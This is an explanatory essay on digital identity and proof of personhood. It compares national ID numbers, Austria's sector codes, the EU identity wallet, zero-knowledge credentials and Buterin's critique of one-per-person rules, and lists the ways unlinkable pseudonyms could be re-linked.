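Government ID systems already reach most people. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) compared seven countries. Estonia's digital ID covers 99% of residents, Singapore's about 97% of citizens and permanent residents aged fifteen or over, and Pakistan's around 96% of the population, or 212 million people. World has enrolled less than a tenth as many people globally as Pakistan's system has. High enrollment does not prove that people like these systems, because Larkin and DiResta found that uptake mostly depended on whether people needed the ID for benefits, banking or a SIM card. In Japan, where people could use most services without the national ID card, 77% had applied for one by 2023.

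A civil register also avoids a problem with the Orb, whose risk of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. Officials add most people to the register once, at birth, on evidence from a hospital or midwife, and remove them at death, so they rarely have to compare a new person with everyone already listed. Immigrants are the main exception, because they arrive with papers that another state issued.

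The court rulings against national identifiers in Germany, the Philippines, Taiwan and Jamaica also support the case for building on government identity. In each country, citizens or legislators successfully challenged in court what the government planned to record. Constitutional rights bind governments directly, whereas people who objected to World mostly had to rely on data protection regulators, and Bavaria's took more than a year and a half to decide.

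States make mistakes too. Larkin and DiResta report more than 7,400 cases in which Japanese personal numbers were linked to the wrong health information. But an official can check such a record against other papers and correct it, and a citizen can appeal if the official refuses. If the Orb wrongly turns someone away, the mistake is hard to prove because the system does not reveal whom they matched.

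The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), the law behind the European wallet, asserts that only the competent authorities of member states can establish a person's identity with a high level of confidence. That is a good reason for a bank to rely on government identity, since it needs to know a customer's legal identity. The argument is weaker for a forum that only wants to count each person once, since a pseudonym party can do that without asking for names.

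### Sweden and Denmark: decades with one number

Sweden has given residents a personal number since 1947 and Denmark since 1968. Both numbers start with the holder's date of birth and include a digit for registered sex. Tax offices, hospitals, employers and banks all use them. In Sweden, anyone can usually get another person's number from the tax agency. These systems are close to what the West German legal committee called impermissible in 1976, yet both countries have remained stable democracies.

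The numbers have also made possible research that would have been difficult with separate files. In 2002 Danish researchers published a study that used the personal number to match vaccination records with psychiatric diagnoses for 537,303 children. They found no higher rate of autism among children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Autism diagnoses were rare, so a reliable answer required a very large group, and matching the records by name would have introduced errors.

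Swedes have accepted the number more readily than the profiles it makes possible. In 1986 the press revealed that sociologists on Project Metropolit had for years been linking records on about 15,000 people born in 1953, most of whom did not know. After a public outcry, the project had to remove the identifying details. Swedish law now lets organisations process the number without consent only where the purpose, the need for secure identification or another weighty reason clearly justifies it. Denmark had a security lapse in 2015, when a health institute posted two unencrypted discs with data on more than five million people and the postal service mistakenly delivered them to a Chinese visa office.

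The Nordic record is strong evidence against the claim that a common number must erode a democracy. It is much weaker evidence on the 1976 warning about an anti-democratic government taking over a number its predecessors introduced with good intentions, because neither country has had such a government since it introduced its number.

### Austria: one root number, many codes

Austria's E-Government Act of 2004 tries to keep the reliability of a single number without putting that number in every file. Each resident has a twelve-digit number in the central register of residents. A state authority encrypts it with a secret key to produce a root number, which other offices may not store. It then combines the root number with the name of a sector, such as health or taxation, and hashes the result:

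sector code = H(root number, sector)

The clinic therefore knows Ana under one code and the tax office under another, and neither can derive the root or the other's code from its own. The encryption step matters because a register number, like a passport number, is easy to guess. Anyone with a good graphics card could hash all trillion twelve-digit values within minutes.

Austrian authorities can still exchange data when the law allows it. The tax office, for example, asks the register authority for Ana's health code and receives an encrypted version that only the health authority can read. Each link between records therefore goes through an office that can check the legal basis and refuse. Companies can have codes too, with their registration number in place of the sector.

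The formula is almost the same as the one Ana's phone used to make her forum pseudonym in the earlier example, but in Austria the state holds the secret. Because the state can recompute every code, Ana would keep hers if she lost her phone, and Ben, the banned ticket seller, could not escape his ban by reporting a lost phone. A court could also order the state to connect two records. If the secret exists only on Ana's phone, nobody else can connect her records, but nobody can restore her pseudonyms if she loses the phone and has no back-up.

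Austria's system therefore protects people well against a curious clerk or a thief who steals one database. It protects them less well against the state, which keeps a universal identifier under restricted access and could change the law that governs that access. Even so, a hostile government would have to take control of one more institution than if every file used a common number.

### The fight over a lifelong European identifier

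The EU had to make 27 national systems work together, including those of Portugal and Hungary, whose constitutional law restricts general identification numbers. A name and date of birth do not always identify a single person, and a hospital in one country may not recognise another country's number. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, member states saw such administrative mismatches as the main obstacle to using electronic identity across borders.

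The European Commission tried to remove the obstacle with a new Article 11a in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the draft would have made states add "a unique and persistent identifier" to the minimum data that identify a person. The wallet would have shared it where the law required identification. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, people would have had one identifier for their whole lives.

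epicenter.works' *eIDAS Policy Paper* (2022), which the Austrian digital rights group wrote with the European network EDRi, asked the legislature to delete the article. The two groups doubted that a user's tap on a screen amounted to free consent, because the organisation asking for identification usually has more power than the person it asks. They also thought the limit to legally required identification was weak, since national parliaments decide what the law requires. A Hungarian law might demand identification at demonstrations, for instance, or an Austrian one might make Facebook identify its users.

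The paper's most far-reaching objection was that a free wallet would cut the cost of checking identities to almost nothing. The groups argued that attempts to make people use their real names on social media had often failed because these checks were too expensive to do on a large scale. The objection applies to any convenient official wallet, with or without a lifelong number.

An EDRi speaker called such identifiers "super cookies", after the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. In 2022 Romana Jerković, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, proposed deleting the wording. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the core of the law in June 2023, and *European Digital Identity*, a statement by Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer, announced that the lifelong number was no longer in the draft at all. epicenter.works wrote "we won" about its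 campaign against the "serial number".

The final Article 11a was retitled "Cross-border identity matching". When a public authority offers a service across borders, its state must match the user unambiguously to the right person, protect the data and prevent profiling. Detailed rules followed in May 2025 and are in force, according to a list kept by GÉANT, the association of European research networks.

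The campaign stopped a Europe-wide number that would have overridden national limits on such numbers, but it left each country's own arrangements roughly as they were. The wallet's identity data must still uniquely represent one person, and separate implementing rules let a state include its own administrative number as an optional field. Sweden can therefore put its personal number in the wallet, and Portugal does not have to create one.

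### What happens when Ana uses the wallet

The regulation sets the general duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), which the Commission amended in July 2026, fills in much of the technical detail. For Ana, the process has five steps:

1. She installs a wallet that her state provides or recognises. The wallet's provider checks that the app is genuine and signs a statement confirming it.
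2. She proves her identity to a high standard, for example with the chip in her identity card. The issuer sends her signed identity data, including her name and date of birth, and ties them to a secret key in tamper-resistant hardware.
3. She adds other signed documents, such as a driving licence or a diploma.
4. A website that wants to use wallets registers with a member state and declares what data it will request. It may not ask for more. When Ana visits, the wallet shows her who is asking and for what.
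5. If she agrees, the wallet sends those items. It keeps a log of the time, the website and the types of data, even if the exchange fails.

Selective disclosure lets a person send one fact from a document without the rest. The issuer adds a random value to each fact, hashes the two together and signs the list of hashes. To prove that she is over 18, Ana reveals only that fact and its random value. The website hashes them, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. The random values stop the website from guessing the other facts. Without them, it could find her date of birth by hashing the roughly 40,000 possible dates.

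What a service receives, and what others could do with it, depends on the request:

| Ana's request | What the service receives | What could be linked |
|---|---|---|
| Open a bank account | Her name, birth date and other legally required data | Any other record with the same details |
| Prove she is over 18 | "Over 18", the list of hashes and the issuer's signature | Visits to different sites, if the wallet reuses the same signed copy |
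| Join a forum under a pseudonym | A code made for that forum | Her visits to that forum |
| Join a forum that also receives her name | The code and her name | Her posts and anything else under her name |

The second row has a weakness that the wallet's designers know about. Each signature is unique, so two sites that receive the same signed copy can tell that they are dealing with the same person. The usual remedy is to issue copies in batches, each with new random values and a new key, and to use each copy only once, so that two sites have nothing in common to compare. But the issuer made all the copies, so if a site handed over the signature, the issuer could look up whose it was.

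The European wallet's standard signatures therefore fall short of the unlinkability that Adler and colleagues required, and the law compensates with a prohibition. The wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data that would allow them to track a user's transactions without the user's explicit permission. The framework must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability, but only where the user does not have to be identified. The preamble urges states to build in zero-knowledge proofs, which would provide the missing unlinkability mathematically, but the implementing rules on wallet functions do not require them.

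The wallet has a few other codes that could identify it. When it collects a document, it shows the issuer a certificate with a position on a revocation list. The Commission's rules acknowledge that this position can identify the wallet. A wallet may not use the same position with two issuers, but if its provider lets it reuse one position with the same issuer, the provider can tell how many issuers Ana deals with and how often. The provider must disclose this choice in its privacy policy, which few users are likely to read.

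The rules require each wallet pseudonym to be unique to one service but do not limit a person to one pseudonym there, a gap that matters more for proof of personhood than for privacy. The original 2024 version referred to the standard behind passkeys, which lets someone register several passkeys at the same site, but the 2026 amendment removed that paragraph. A forum that accepts a pseudonym alone can therefore recognise Ana's account when she returns but cannot rule out that she has another. Since a state may recognise several wallets, any limit would also have to work across all of them. For the vote on the bus route, the city would have to ask for identifying data or wait for a wallet that can produce something like a nullifier.

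The law does give Ana a right that no private scheme can create. A service may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires identification. The largest online platforms that require users to log in must accept the wallet from users who choose it. Nobody may be put at a disadvantage for not having a wallet.

### Why not just upload a passport?

Many websites already check identity documents by asking users for a photograph of one. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into the systems of a customer support contractor. Discord estimated that the breach might have exposed images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them to contest decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have taken far more. South Korea's old real-name rule for websites had also left companies holding data that attackers wanted.

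A photograph of an identity document discloses a name, a face, a birth date and often an address, when the service only needs to know whether the user is an adult. With the wallet, Discord could have received a signed "over 18", and a thief would have learned only that a certain account belonged to an adult. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, by Woodruff, Balfanz and colleagues, also notes that a digital ID can show someone's age without their address. The researchers work at Google, which has a commercial interest in this market through Google Wallet, but the point does not depend on their employer. The signature is also much harder to fake than a photograph.

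Wallets will probably not end uploads, though. The images in the Discord case came from appeals by people whom the ordinary check had failed. The EU requires services to keep other ways in for people without a wallet, and some of those people will still have to upload a photograph of a passport. Woodruff and colleagues also list surveillance and large data breaches among the risks of digital identity. The objection about cost also remains, because a check that is safe and free may spread to sites that would never have asked for a passport. Wallets make each check less harmful, but whether they reduce the total harm depends on how many more checks there are.

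### Where the rollout stands in December 2026

The regulation requires every member state to offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the first technical rules taking effect. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), dates that to 24 December 2024, which makes the deadline 24 December 2026. Banks, telecoms companies and other private services that must use strong authentication have until December 2027 to accept the wallets.

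Almost all EU states will be late with their digital identity wallets. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three that had delivered and 24 that would miss the deadline. Liang (2026), in *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reported that Romania launched its ROWallet that month. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would make it. His account may differ from the earlier ones because a state can release an app before it is certified. Ozols also said that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

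Latvia now expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Biometric Update's *Czechia’s EUDI Wallet to go live in early 2027* gives a similar date for the full Czech version. There were signs of delay in the spring, when Biometric Update quoted a report on a joint test in which fewer than a quarter of member states had taken part with working wallet applications. The report also described bringing issuers and services into the system as a weak point.

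Privacy groups complain instead that the Commission's technical rules weaken what the regulation promised, according to MLex's *EUDI Wallet rules dilute privacy safeguards, digital rights groups say*. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) also reports warnings that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The delay at least leaves time to add stronger cryptography before hundreds of millions of people have the app.

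### Proofs from documents people already have

Some developers use passports instead of waiting for the wallet. A phone can read the signed data on a passport's chip and make a zero-knowledge proof that, for example, a recognised state signed the data and the birth date in it is more than 18 years ago. The service checks the proof against the published keys of passport authorities without receiving the holder's name, and the state does not learn that anyone used the passport.

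Driving licences on phones can work the same way. In 2024 Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, cryptographers at Google, showed that a phone could prove facts from a standard mobile licence in about 1.2 seconds. The issuing authority did not have to change how it signs licences, which matters because thousands of offices and devices depend on the existing signatures. Google has since built the technique into its wallet for age checks and published the code. In European wallets, it would prevent an issuer and a service from identifying Ana by comparing signatures.

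Passports are less secure for this purpose than mobile licences. A mobile licence has a secret key in the phone's hardware, so the proof can also show that the right phone is present. Many passport checks show only that the data are genuine, so a hotel clerk or border officer who once read Ana's chip and kept the data could make the same proof. Some passports also have a secret key that the chip never reveals, which solves the problem if the software uses it.

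Counting people is harder still. A nullifier made from passport data would change when Ana renewed her passport, and the issuing state could calculate it. Developers can prevent the state from calculating it by using the passport only to enrol a random secret, as in Adler and colleagues' design, but the system still has to record which passports have enrolled. If it stores a plain hash of each passport's data, the issuing state can find out which of its citizens have joined, though not where they have used the credential.

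## The case against any one-per-person rule

Some critics think the harm in iris and passport schemes comes from the hardest part, counting each person exactly once. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in a June 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge). Even if the cryptography worked and nobody could link a person's pseudonyms at different services, he expected people to lose their second accounts, to have no defence against anyone who could demand their secret, and to have no way around an issuer's mistakes. He blamed the rule against second identities, whether the issuer scans eyes or reads passports.

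Buterin did not oppose proof of personhood itself. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), he had judged that the Orb protected privacy better than schemes that publish people's faces or friendships. He also feared that without any proof of personhood, official identity systems, money and small closed communities would dominate the internet.

### Losing the second account

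Unlinkability keeps Ana's forum account separate from her clinic account, but it doesn't let her have two accounts at the forum. Suppose she posts about gardening there under her own name and wants to ask how to leave a violent husband. Today she would open another account. Under a strict one-per-person limit, her phone would compute the same pseudonym again, so she could only ask under the name her husband knows.

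The cryptography doesn't require a limit of one account per person. Adler and colleagues described a social network that allows three unlinkable accounts per credential, and Buterin's 2023 essay suggested five profiles. By 2025 he expected services to settle on one account. A service adopts the credential because it wants fewer accounts per person, and every extra account gives a banned seller another chance to return. This is still a forecast, since few large services require such a credential, and a social network that profits from activity has some reason to let people keep several accounts.

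*Clear Human Web* proposes a compromise in which each person gets a limited number of tokens per site in each period. Ana could use one token for each of two accounts, and the site could not link the accounts. But with plain tokens, the site also could not recognise Ben if he returned after being banned.

### Handing over the secret

Since 2019 most applicants for American visas have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. Leaving one out is risky, but officials have no complete list to check against. If all of Ana's pseudonyms come from one secret, an official who obtains it can compute her pseudonym at every service and search for each one. An employer could demand the secret from a job applicant. Kalos and Bernstein's regulator, who makes buyers of chemicals hand over their secrets, would be using this power for a purpose many people might support.

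In a 2023 essay, Buterin proposed locking the key inside the phone's hardware, so that a government would have to make people use its own app to get direct access. That would make coercion more visible, but might not stop a government willing to use force. A single key adds little risk for people who stay logged in to everything on one phone, because whoever seizes the phone already has their accounts. It adds the most risk for people who deliberately keep their identities separate, such as journalists and dissidents.

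A strict limit also makes mistakes harder to escape. When a website wrongly blocks someone today, they can often try another email address. If the only accepted issuer mistakes an applicant for someone already enrolled, every service that relies on it will refuse her. Meanwhile, a person with two passports may get two credentials, and an intelligence agency that controls a passport office could create thousands.

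Ford's pseudonym parties keep the limit but avoid much of this damage. Ford proposes tokens that last only until the next event, a week to a year later, so a coerced token would expose at most a year of activity. Anyone the organisers missed, or who lost their phone, could attend the next event without documents. The danger from coercion and error depends partly on how long a credential lasts, but any one-per-person limit rules out a second account.

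### Why payment is not enough

A service could avoid counting people by charging for accounts. The American forum Something Awful has long charged about $10, and a banned user has to pay again. One person could then have as many accounts as they were willing to pay for.

For some purposes, Buterin accepts charging a price to deter attackers, but he does not accept it as a general replacement for identity. In his 2023 essay, he notes that a price high enough to deter attackers may also shut out honest people on low incomes. A scheme meant to give everyone an equal share of money also cannot sensibly charge them for it first.

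Voting is a harder case. Suppose a company has ten times as much money as a shop and ten times as much at stake in a decision. If votes have a fixed price, the company can buy ten times as many, and each is worth ten times as much to it, so it gains a hundred times as much from voting. It therefore has far more reason to study and exploit the rules. Buterin also argued in 2025 that $100,000 held by one person should count for less than the same sum spread among 1,000 people, who bring separate knowledge and whose errors partly cancel out.

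A fixed price may also deter attackers less than it seems to. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines the cost of an additional identity when an attacker can share resources among several. For example, requiring a dedicated phone line raises the price of the first account, but the same phone may serve for hundreds. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes structural limits on defences whose cost rises only in proportion to the number of identities.

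### N identities for N squared

Buterin's ideal is that N identities should cost N². This matches the arithmetic of the company and the shop, since N times as many votes, each worth N times as much, bring N² times the benefit. By contrast, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* describes the strict ideal as a free first key and an infinite price for every later one. If one identity costs $1, the prices compare as follows:

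| Identities held by one person | Fixed price | N² price | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | Free |
| 10 | $10 | $100 | Impossible |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Impossible |

If N identities cost N² dollars in total, the second costs $3, the tenth $19 and the thousandth $1,999. Ana would pay $4 for two accounts, while the operator who wants 10,000 would pay $100 million.

If N identities cost N² dollars, the first costs $1 and the second costs $3, but nobody can charge a buyer $3 without knowing that they already have an identity. Buterin's 2023 essay suggested building the formula into the proof-of-personhood protocol, but the protocol would still need to count people. Buyers can also avoid the higher prices by cooperating. If 100 accomplices buy ten identities each, they pay $100 apiece, and 1,000 identities cost $10,000 instead of $1 million.

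### Plural identity

By 2025 Buterin was looking for a system that would make extra identities steadily harder to get without anyone setting a price. He called it pluralistic identity, meaning that no single person, institution or platform dominates the issuing of identities.

One way to enforce a one-per-person rule is a social graph of members who vouch for one another. Buterin's 2023 essay describes several such schemes. Circles has no single list of members, and each user judges others by their connections to people that user already trusts. BrightID users join a video call and verify one another. Besides vouching, Proof of Humanity requires a video and a deposit from each applicant and allows time for challenges. If an online court finds the video false, the applicant loses the deposit and the challenger gets a reward.

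Circles fits the 2025 argument best. Ana could use her own name with one group and a pseudonym with another, but for each further identity she would have to find a new group of people and take time to win their trust. BrightID and Proof of Humanity also rely on vouching, but they use it to enforce one account per person.

Plural identity also exists wherever a website accepts several kinds of login, such as a Google account, a phone number or a passport. Most people can get two or three of these, but few can get twenty. Someone wrongly refused by one issuer can use another, and a coercer cannot be sure that a victim has revealed all their identities.

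This protection works only if no issuer comes close to universal use. A website that accepts only an issuer covering 40% of its public turns away the other 60%, so it has a strong reason to accept others. If one issuer covers 99%, the website loses only 1% of its public by dropping the rest, and Ana's other identities become useless there. National systems are a nearer danger than World because Estonia's already reaches nearly every resident, while World has enrolled about 0.2% of humanity. A law can preserve the alternatives, as the EU's does by forbidding services to disadvantage people without a wallet, but people's ability to use several identities then depends on enforcement.

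Defenders of personhood credentials share some of this concern. Adler and colleagues rejected a single issuer. One of them, Renée DiResta, warns of a "personhood oligopoly" in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* and wants people to have ways to recover when an issuer fails them. World can reply that its protocol is not tied to one issuer either. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that a World representative had described the protocol as a system of issuers, wallets and services. But if every issuer's proof leads to the same account, people have more ways to enrol but still only one identity.

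### Objections to the check itself

Civil liberties groups object even to identity checks that do not enforce a one-per-person rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes any national ID scheme, however decentralised or cryptographically strong. On its page about digital identity, EFF argues that a government with a central database of identities already has too much power over the people in it, and that digital ID can only increase that power. Where governments introduce digital ID anyway, EFF wants it to be optional, with a right to paper documents and a back-up for when the digital system fails.

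Better cryptography addresses only some of the objections to a one-per-person rule. EFF pointed out in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs do not limit what information a website requests or how often. Someone who now shows a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites and apps every day. In August 2026, EFF added that issuers could track each use of a credential, and that an authoritarian government could press issuers to cut a person off from the internet.

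The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, replied that EFF was criticising bad implementations. It said a properly designed system can prevent the issuer from learning where someone presents a proof. This is right about tracking, and Adler and colleagues' design has that property. But the objection about refusal remains, because their credentials have to expire or go through periodic checks. An issuer can therefore decline to renew a person's credential even if it cannot see what that person does online.

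Opposition extends well beyond EFF. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reported in March 2026 that nearly 400 scientists and academics had signed a letter arguing that age checks for internet services do more harm than good. In Britain, EFF joined Mozilla, the Tor Project and the Open Rights Group in warning that new rules could force people to verify their identity to use the web.

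Most of these texts concern age checks, which don't limit anyone to one account, so they apply to proof of personhood only where it is required for entry. On its *Online Anonymity and Identity* page, the American Civil Liberties Union calls Texas's age verification law unconstitutional, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law for websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. A rule requiring proof of personhood to discuss politics would face a stronger objection, because the court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995.

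Public opinion also depends on what the credentials are used for. DiResta reports a survey in which more than 75% of Americans said they would use them for financial or medical services, but only about 25% for social media.

### Can social graphs replace the limit?

Fake accounts can vouch for one another, so defences that use social graphs look for the few links between fakes and real people. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes how systems such as SybilRank spread trust from trusted accounts along short random walks. Suppose 10,000 real people have 100,000 connections among themselves, and attackers have persuaded some of them to add 100 connections to fakes. A ten-step walk from a typical real person then reaches the fakes about once in 200 tries, however many fakes there are.

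The method assumes that honest users are well connected to one another. If someone has only two connections and one is a fake, half the walks that start from them go straight to the fakes. Attackers can therefore target users at the edge of the network, and research summarised in the same paper found that this defeats this family of defences. A real village with few outside contacts can also look much like a cluster of fakes.

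The graph also does not stop someone with separate circles of friends from collecting several identities. In *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?* (2022), White finds this weakness in BrightID and adds that the system exposes a web of relationships. Ford argues that vouching strict enough to work must invade privacy and exclude people. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) warns that undetected duplicates in Proof of Humanity become more plausible as the registry grows, because its security depends on members staying vigilant.

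Buterin concedes in a 2023 essay that social graphs could let a rich, well-connected person collect more identities than others, and that newcomers must already know a member. He suggests starting the graphs with tens of millions of people who have biometric IDs, which would help the graphs grow but make them depend at first on a one-per-person system. DiResta adds that vouching may shut out dissidents and isolated people, some of whom need pseudonyms most.

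### Where one person must have one vote

Ford requires that everyone have exactly one vote, with no way to buy more. If N votes cost N² dollars, an operator would need about $16 million to buy 4,001 votes and outvote the 4,000 residents on the bus route. That would protect the bus route, but the price might be worth paying in a larger decision, and accomplices could lower it. An equal payment to every person has the same problem, because each extra identity takes another person's share.

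Strict uniqueness does not guarantee equal influence either. Idena, a cryptocurrency launched in 2019, required its users to solve puzzles at the same time every one to three weeks to show that each account belonged to a different person. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that the checks kept out bots. But some organisers paid people to pass them and hand over their accounts, which earned as little as $2 to $14 a session. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts. The finding is more credible because Nikulin founded Idena, so it counts against his own project.

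Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that a larger network would not solve this, since people might join one they distrust just to avoid being outvoted. They prefer many identity systems suited to different communities. Polling booths limit vote buying in ordinary elections because nobody can check how a person voted, and Ford wants pseudonym parties to provide a similar moment of privacy.

A vote's need for a strict one-per-person rule does not justify imposing that rule on a forum. A city could issue a credential valid only for its own votes, leaving residents free to have two accounts on a forum. That separation would last only while nobody else could demand the city's credential.

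## Whether an unlinkable credential is still a universal identifier

Buterin's objections to the one-per-person rule hold even if nobody can link a person's pseudonyms. Defenders of personhood credentials can answer that unlinkability at least ends the older fear of a universal identifier, because the clinic, the tax office and the forum no longer share a code for each person. Their opponents reply that an issuer can refuse someone a second credential only if it can recognise them, so a universal identifier must still exist somewhere. The answer depends on what makes an identifier universal and how easily someone could restore the links that the cryptography removes.

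### The eight criteria of 1973

The HEW committee that opposed a universal identifier also defined one. *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier* describes it as a systematically assigned label that, at least in theory, distinguishes a person from everyone else, and lists eight criteria it must meet. The table applies these criteria to the Social Security number (using the committee's own judgments), an Austrian sector code, the nullifier a service receives from World ID, and the iris code that World stores in secret-shared pieces.

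| Criterion | Social Security number, 1973 | Austrian sector code | World ID nullifier | Stored iris code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness: one label per person, one person per label | No, millions had several | Only within one sector | Only for one service and action | Nearly, but there are two per person and each scan differs slightly |
| Permanence: never changes | Almost always | Yes, within the sector | Yes, for that action | Yes |
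| Ubiquity: everyone has one | Most adults, fewer children | Nearly all residents | About 0.2% of humanity | About 0.2% of humanity |
| Availability: anyone who needs it can get or check it | Increasingly | Only that sector's offices | Only that service | No single party can read it |
| Indispensability: incentives make people report it correctly | Increasingly | Unnecessary, since the state computes it | Only where services demand it | Only at enrolment |
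| Arbitrariness: contains no information | No, it shows the state of issue | Yes | Yes | No, it describes the eye |
| Brevity: as short as possible | Nine digits, where six letters and digits would do | No | No | No, 12,800 bits |
| Reliability: reveals copying errors | No | Machines copy it | Yes, the proof would fail | Tolerates small errors |

None of the four meets every criterion. The committee concluded that the Social Security number only approximated a universal identifier, but still feared it. A poor identifier can do as much harm as a good one if enough organisations share it, and it also leads officials to the wrong person's file.

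Brevity and reliability matter less now that machines copy the codes. Availability matters most, because two organisations can join their files only if both can get the same code for Ana. The Austrian code and the nullifier are designed to fail on availability. The iris code lasts for life, is almost unique and is always with her. It fails on availability only because of how World stores it.

The full 1973 HEW report also lists the dangers of a universal identifier. Institutions could trace people through their records, and would have a reason to pool those records. An unlinkable credential largely removes these two dangers, which depend on a shared label. It does not remove the others on the list, which are that the identifier would need a bureaucracy to run it, that officials could threaten to confiscate the card, and that the register behind it could become the basis of a national system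 of dossiers. A personhood credential also needs an issuer, which can refuse to renew it and keeps a list of everyone enrolled.

The committee feared that people could no longer make a fresh start. With an unlinkable credential, Ana can make a fresh start at a new service, where nobody recognises her, but she can't make one at the forum.

The committee also thought that the Social Security number could not guarantee identity without a stable physical feature such as a fingerprint. It preferred less efficient welfare administration to a universal identifier with fingerprinted cards. World's enrolment uses such a feature but does not require a name.

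### Does the German reasoning of 1983 apply?

The German judges objected to a uniform identifier "or its substitute" because officials could use it to combine registers into a profile of the whole person. This objection does not apply to a service-specific pseudonym, because nobody can combine registers with a code that exists in only one of them.

An unlinkable credential may still be a universal identifier if somebody can convert one pseudonym into another. The current text of Austria's E-Government Act, *E-GovG* (2024), gives this power to the minister responsible for digital affairs, who may have the interior ministry calculate the root numbers. The authority may create a sector code without the person's participation only where an office needs it for lawful processing, such as helping another authority. When it sends an office another sector's code, it mixes changing data into the encryption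 so that even the encrypted code can't be used to identify the person. Digital Austria's *Sector-specific personal identifier (ssPIN)* describes the authority's own use of its power to determine codes as exceptional.

Encrypted codes are nevertheless sent often. The login page of the Austrian government portal oesterreich.gv.at lists one readable code and a dozen encrypted ones for other areas among the data it transmits. The portal cannot read the encrypted codes, but the offices they are meant for can. Austria has thus replaced the common number with a conversion service, which whoever controls it can use as a substitute for that number. The 1983 judgment would probably allow such a service if a clear statute authorised each link and safeguards limited it. A service that could convert any code for any purpose would be much harder to defend.

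The judges also feared that people would hold back if they merely suspected they were being tracked, which could happen even if the cryptography works perfectly. But the right the court recognised protects personal data, and a nullifier that nobody can link to a person is barely personal data. The judges' reasoning therefore applies much more clearly to enrolment, when an issuer handles a passport or scans an eye, than to later use of the credential.

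### How the links can return

All of this assumes that the pseudonyms stay unlinkable. There are at least seven ways in which they might not.

| Route | Who must cheat | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment database | The issuer, or a thief who copies it | Keep no record of which credential each person received |
| Issuer testing its own list of identifiers | The issuer | A random secret that only the user holds |
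| Colluding servers | As many operators as it takes to rebuild the secret | Independent operators under different governments |
| Small user groups | Nobody, if the service may ask for extra facts | Large groups and few facts |
| Timing and device data | An issuer and a service that compare logs | Delays and network relays |
| Account recovery | Whoever can restore the account | A back-up that only the user can unlock |
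| Writing style | Nobody, if the posts are public | None that works reliably |

A thief who steals a well-designed enrolment database learns who has a credential but not where they used it. In BioBind, an enrolment protocol by Wang and colleagues, the station that scans a person receives only a hash of a secret the person chose, so it cannot compute their pseudonyms. Having a credential can still be sensitive information, for example if the issuer serves only refugees.

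An issuer can find out more if the pseudonym depends on something the issuer already knows. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that gives each person one nullifier. Several servers, each with part of a secret key, compute it from an identifier that the issuer has certified. The servers see that identifier only in scrambled form. This hides people from the public, and from the servers unless enough of them collude. But an issuer could still find Ana's nullifier by making itself a credential with her identifier, going through the protocol in her place, and looking up the result in the public registry.

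Vozda and colleagues' prototype took about 65 seconds to make a proof on one processor thread. At that speed, an issuer with 1,000 threads could test a country of nine million people in about a week. Server operators might notice nine million extra requests and could limit them. But an issuer looking for one dissident needs only one request, which would look like any other.

Ordinary single sign-on, in which people use one account to log in to many sites, has a similar weakness. Apple and others give each site a different pseudonym for the same user, but the company running the login sees which site the user visits. *OPPID*, by Kroschewski, Lehmann and Özbay, describes a system in which the company computes the pseudonym without learning the site, in 2 to 12 milliseconds for each party. The company and the sites could still trace users by colluding, and Kroschewski and colleagues argue that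 no such system can prevent this if users hold no keys of their own. Without such keys, the company can do everything a user can do when logging in, so it can log in as that user and ask the site which account opened.

A secret that exists only on Ana's phone prevents this. But she has to store it safely, copy it to her other devices and keep a back-up. Kroschewski and colleagues blame this burden for the limited adoption of anonymous credentials. Account recovery relieves the burden but can bring the weakness back. In World ID 4.0, for example, anyone who can add a key to Ana's account to recover it could also use that key to compute her nullifiers. A back-up code in her desk drawer avoids this risk, but many people will lose theirs.

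Collusion among servers is hard to detect because operators can pool their pieces of a secret without leaving a trace. The pieces may also leak one at a time over several years. Operators can reduce that risk by regularly replacing all the pieces with new ones that encode the same secret, because old pieces can't be combined with new ones.

People in small groups can be identified even when nobody breaks the rules. Suppose 40,000 people hold credentials from Ana's issuer, and the forum also asks for her postcode and year of birth. If one in 200 holders shares her postcode and one in 60 shares her birth year, only about three people will match on average. Large issuers hide their users better, but this conflicts with the goal of having many competing issuers, unless the proof also hides which issuer granted the credential.

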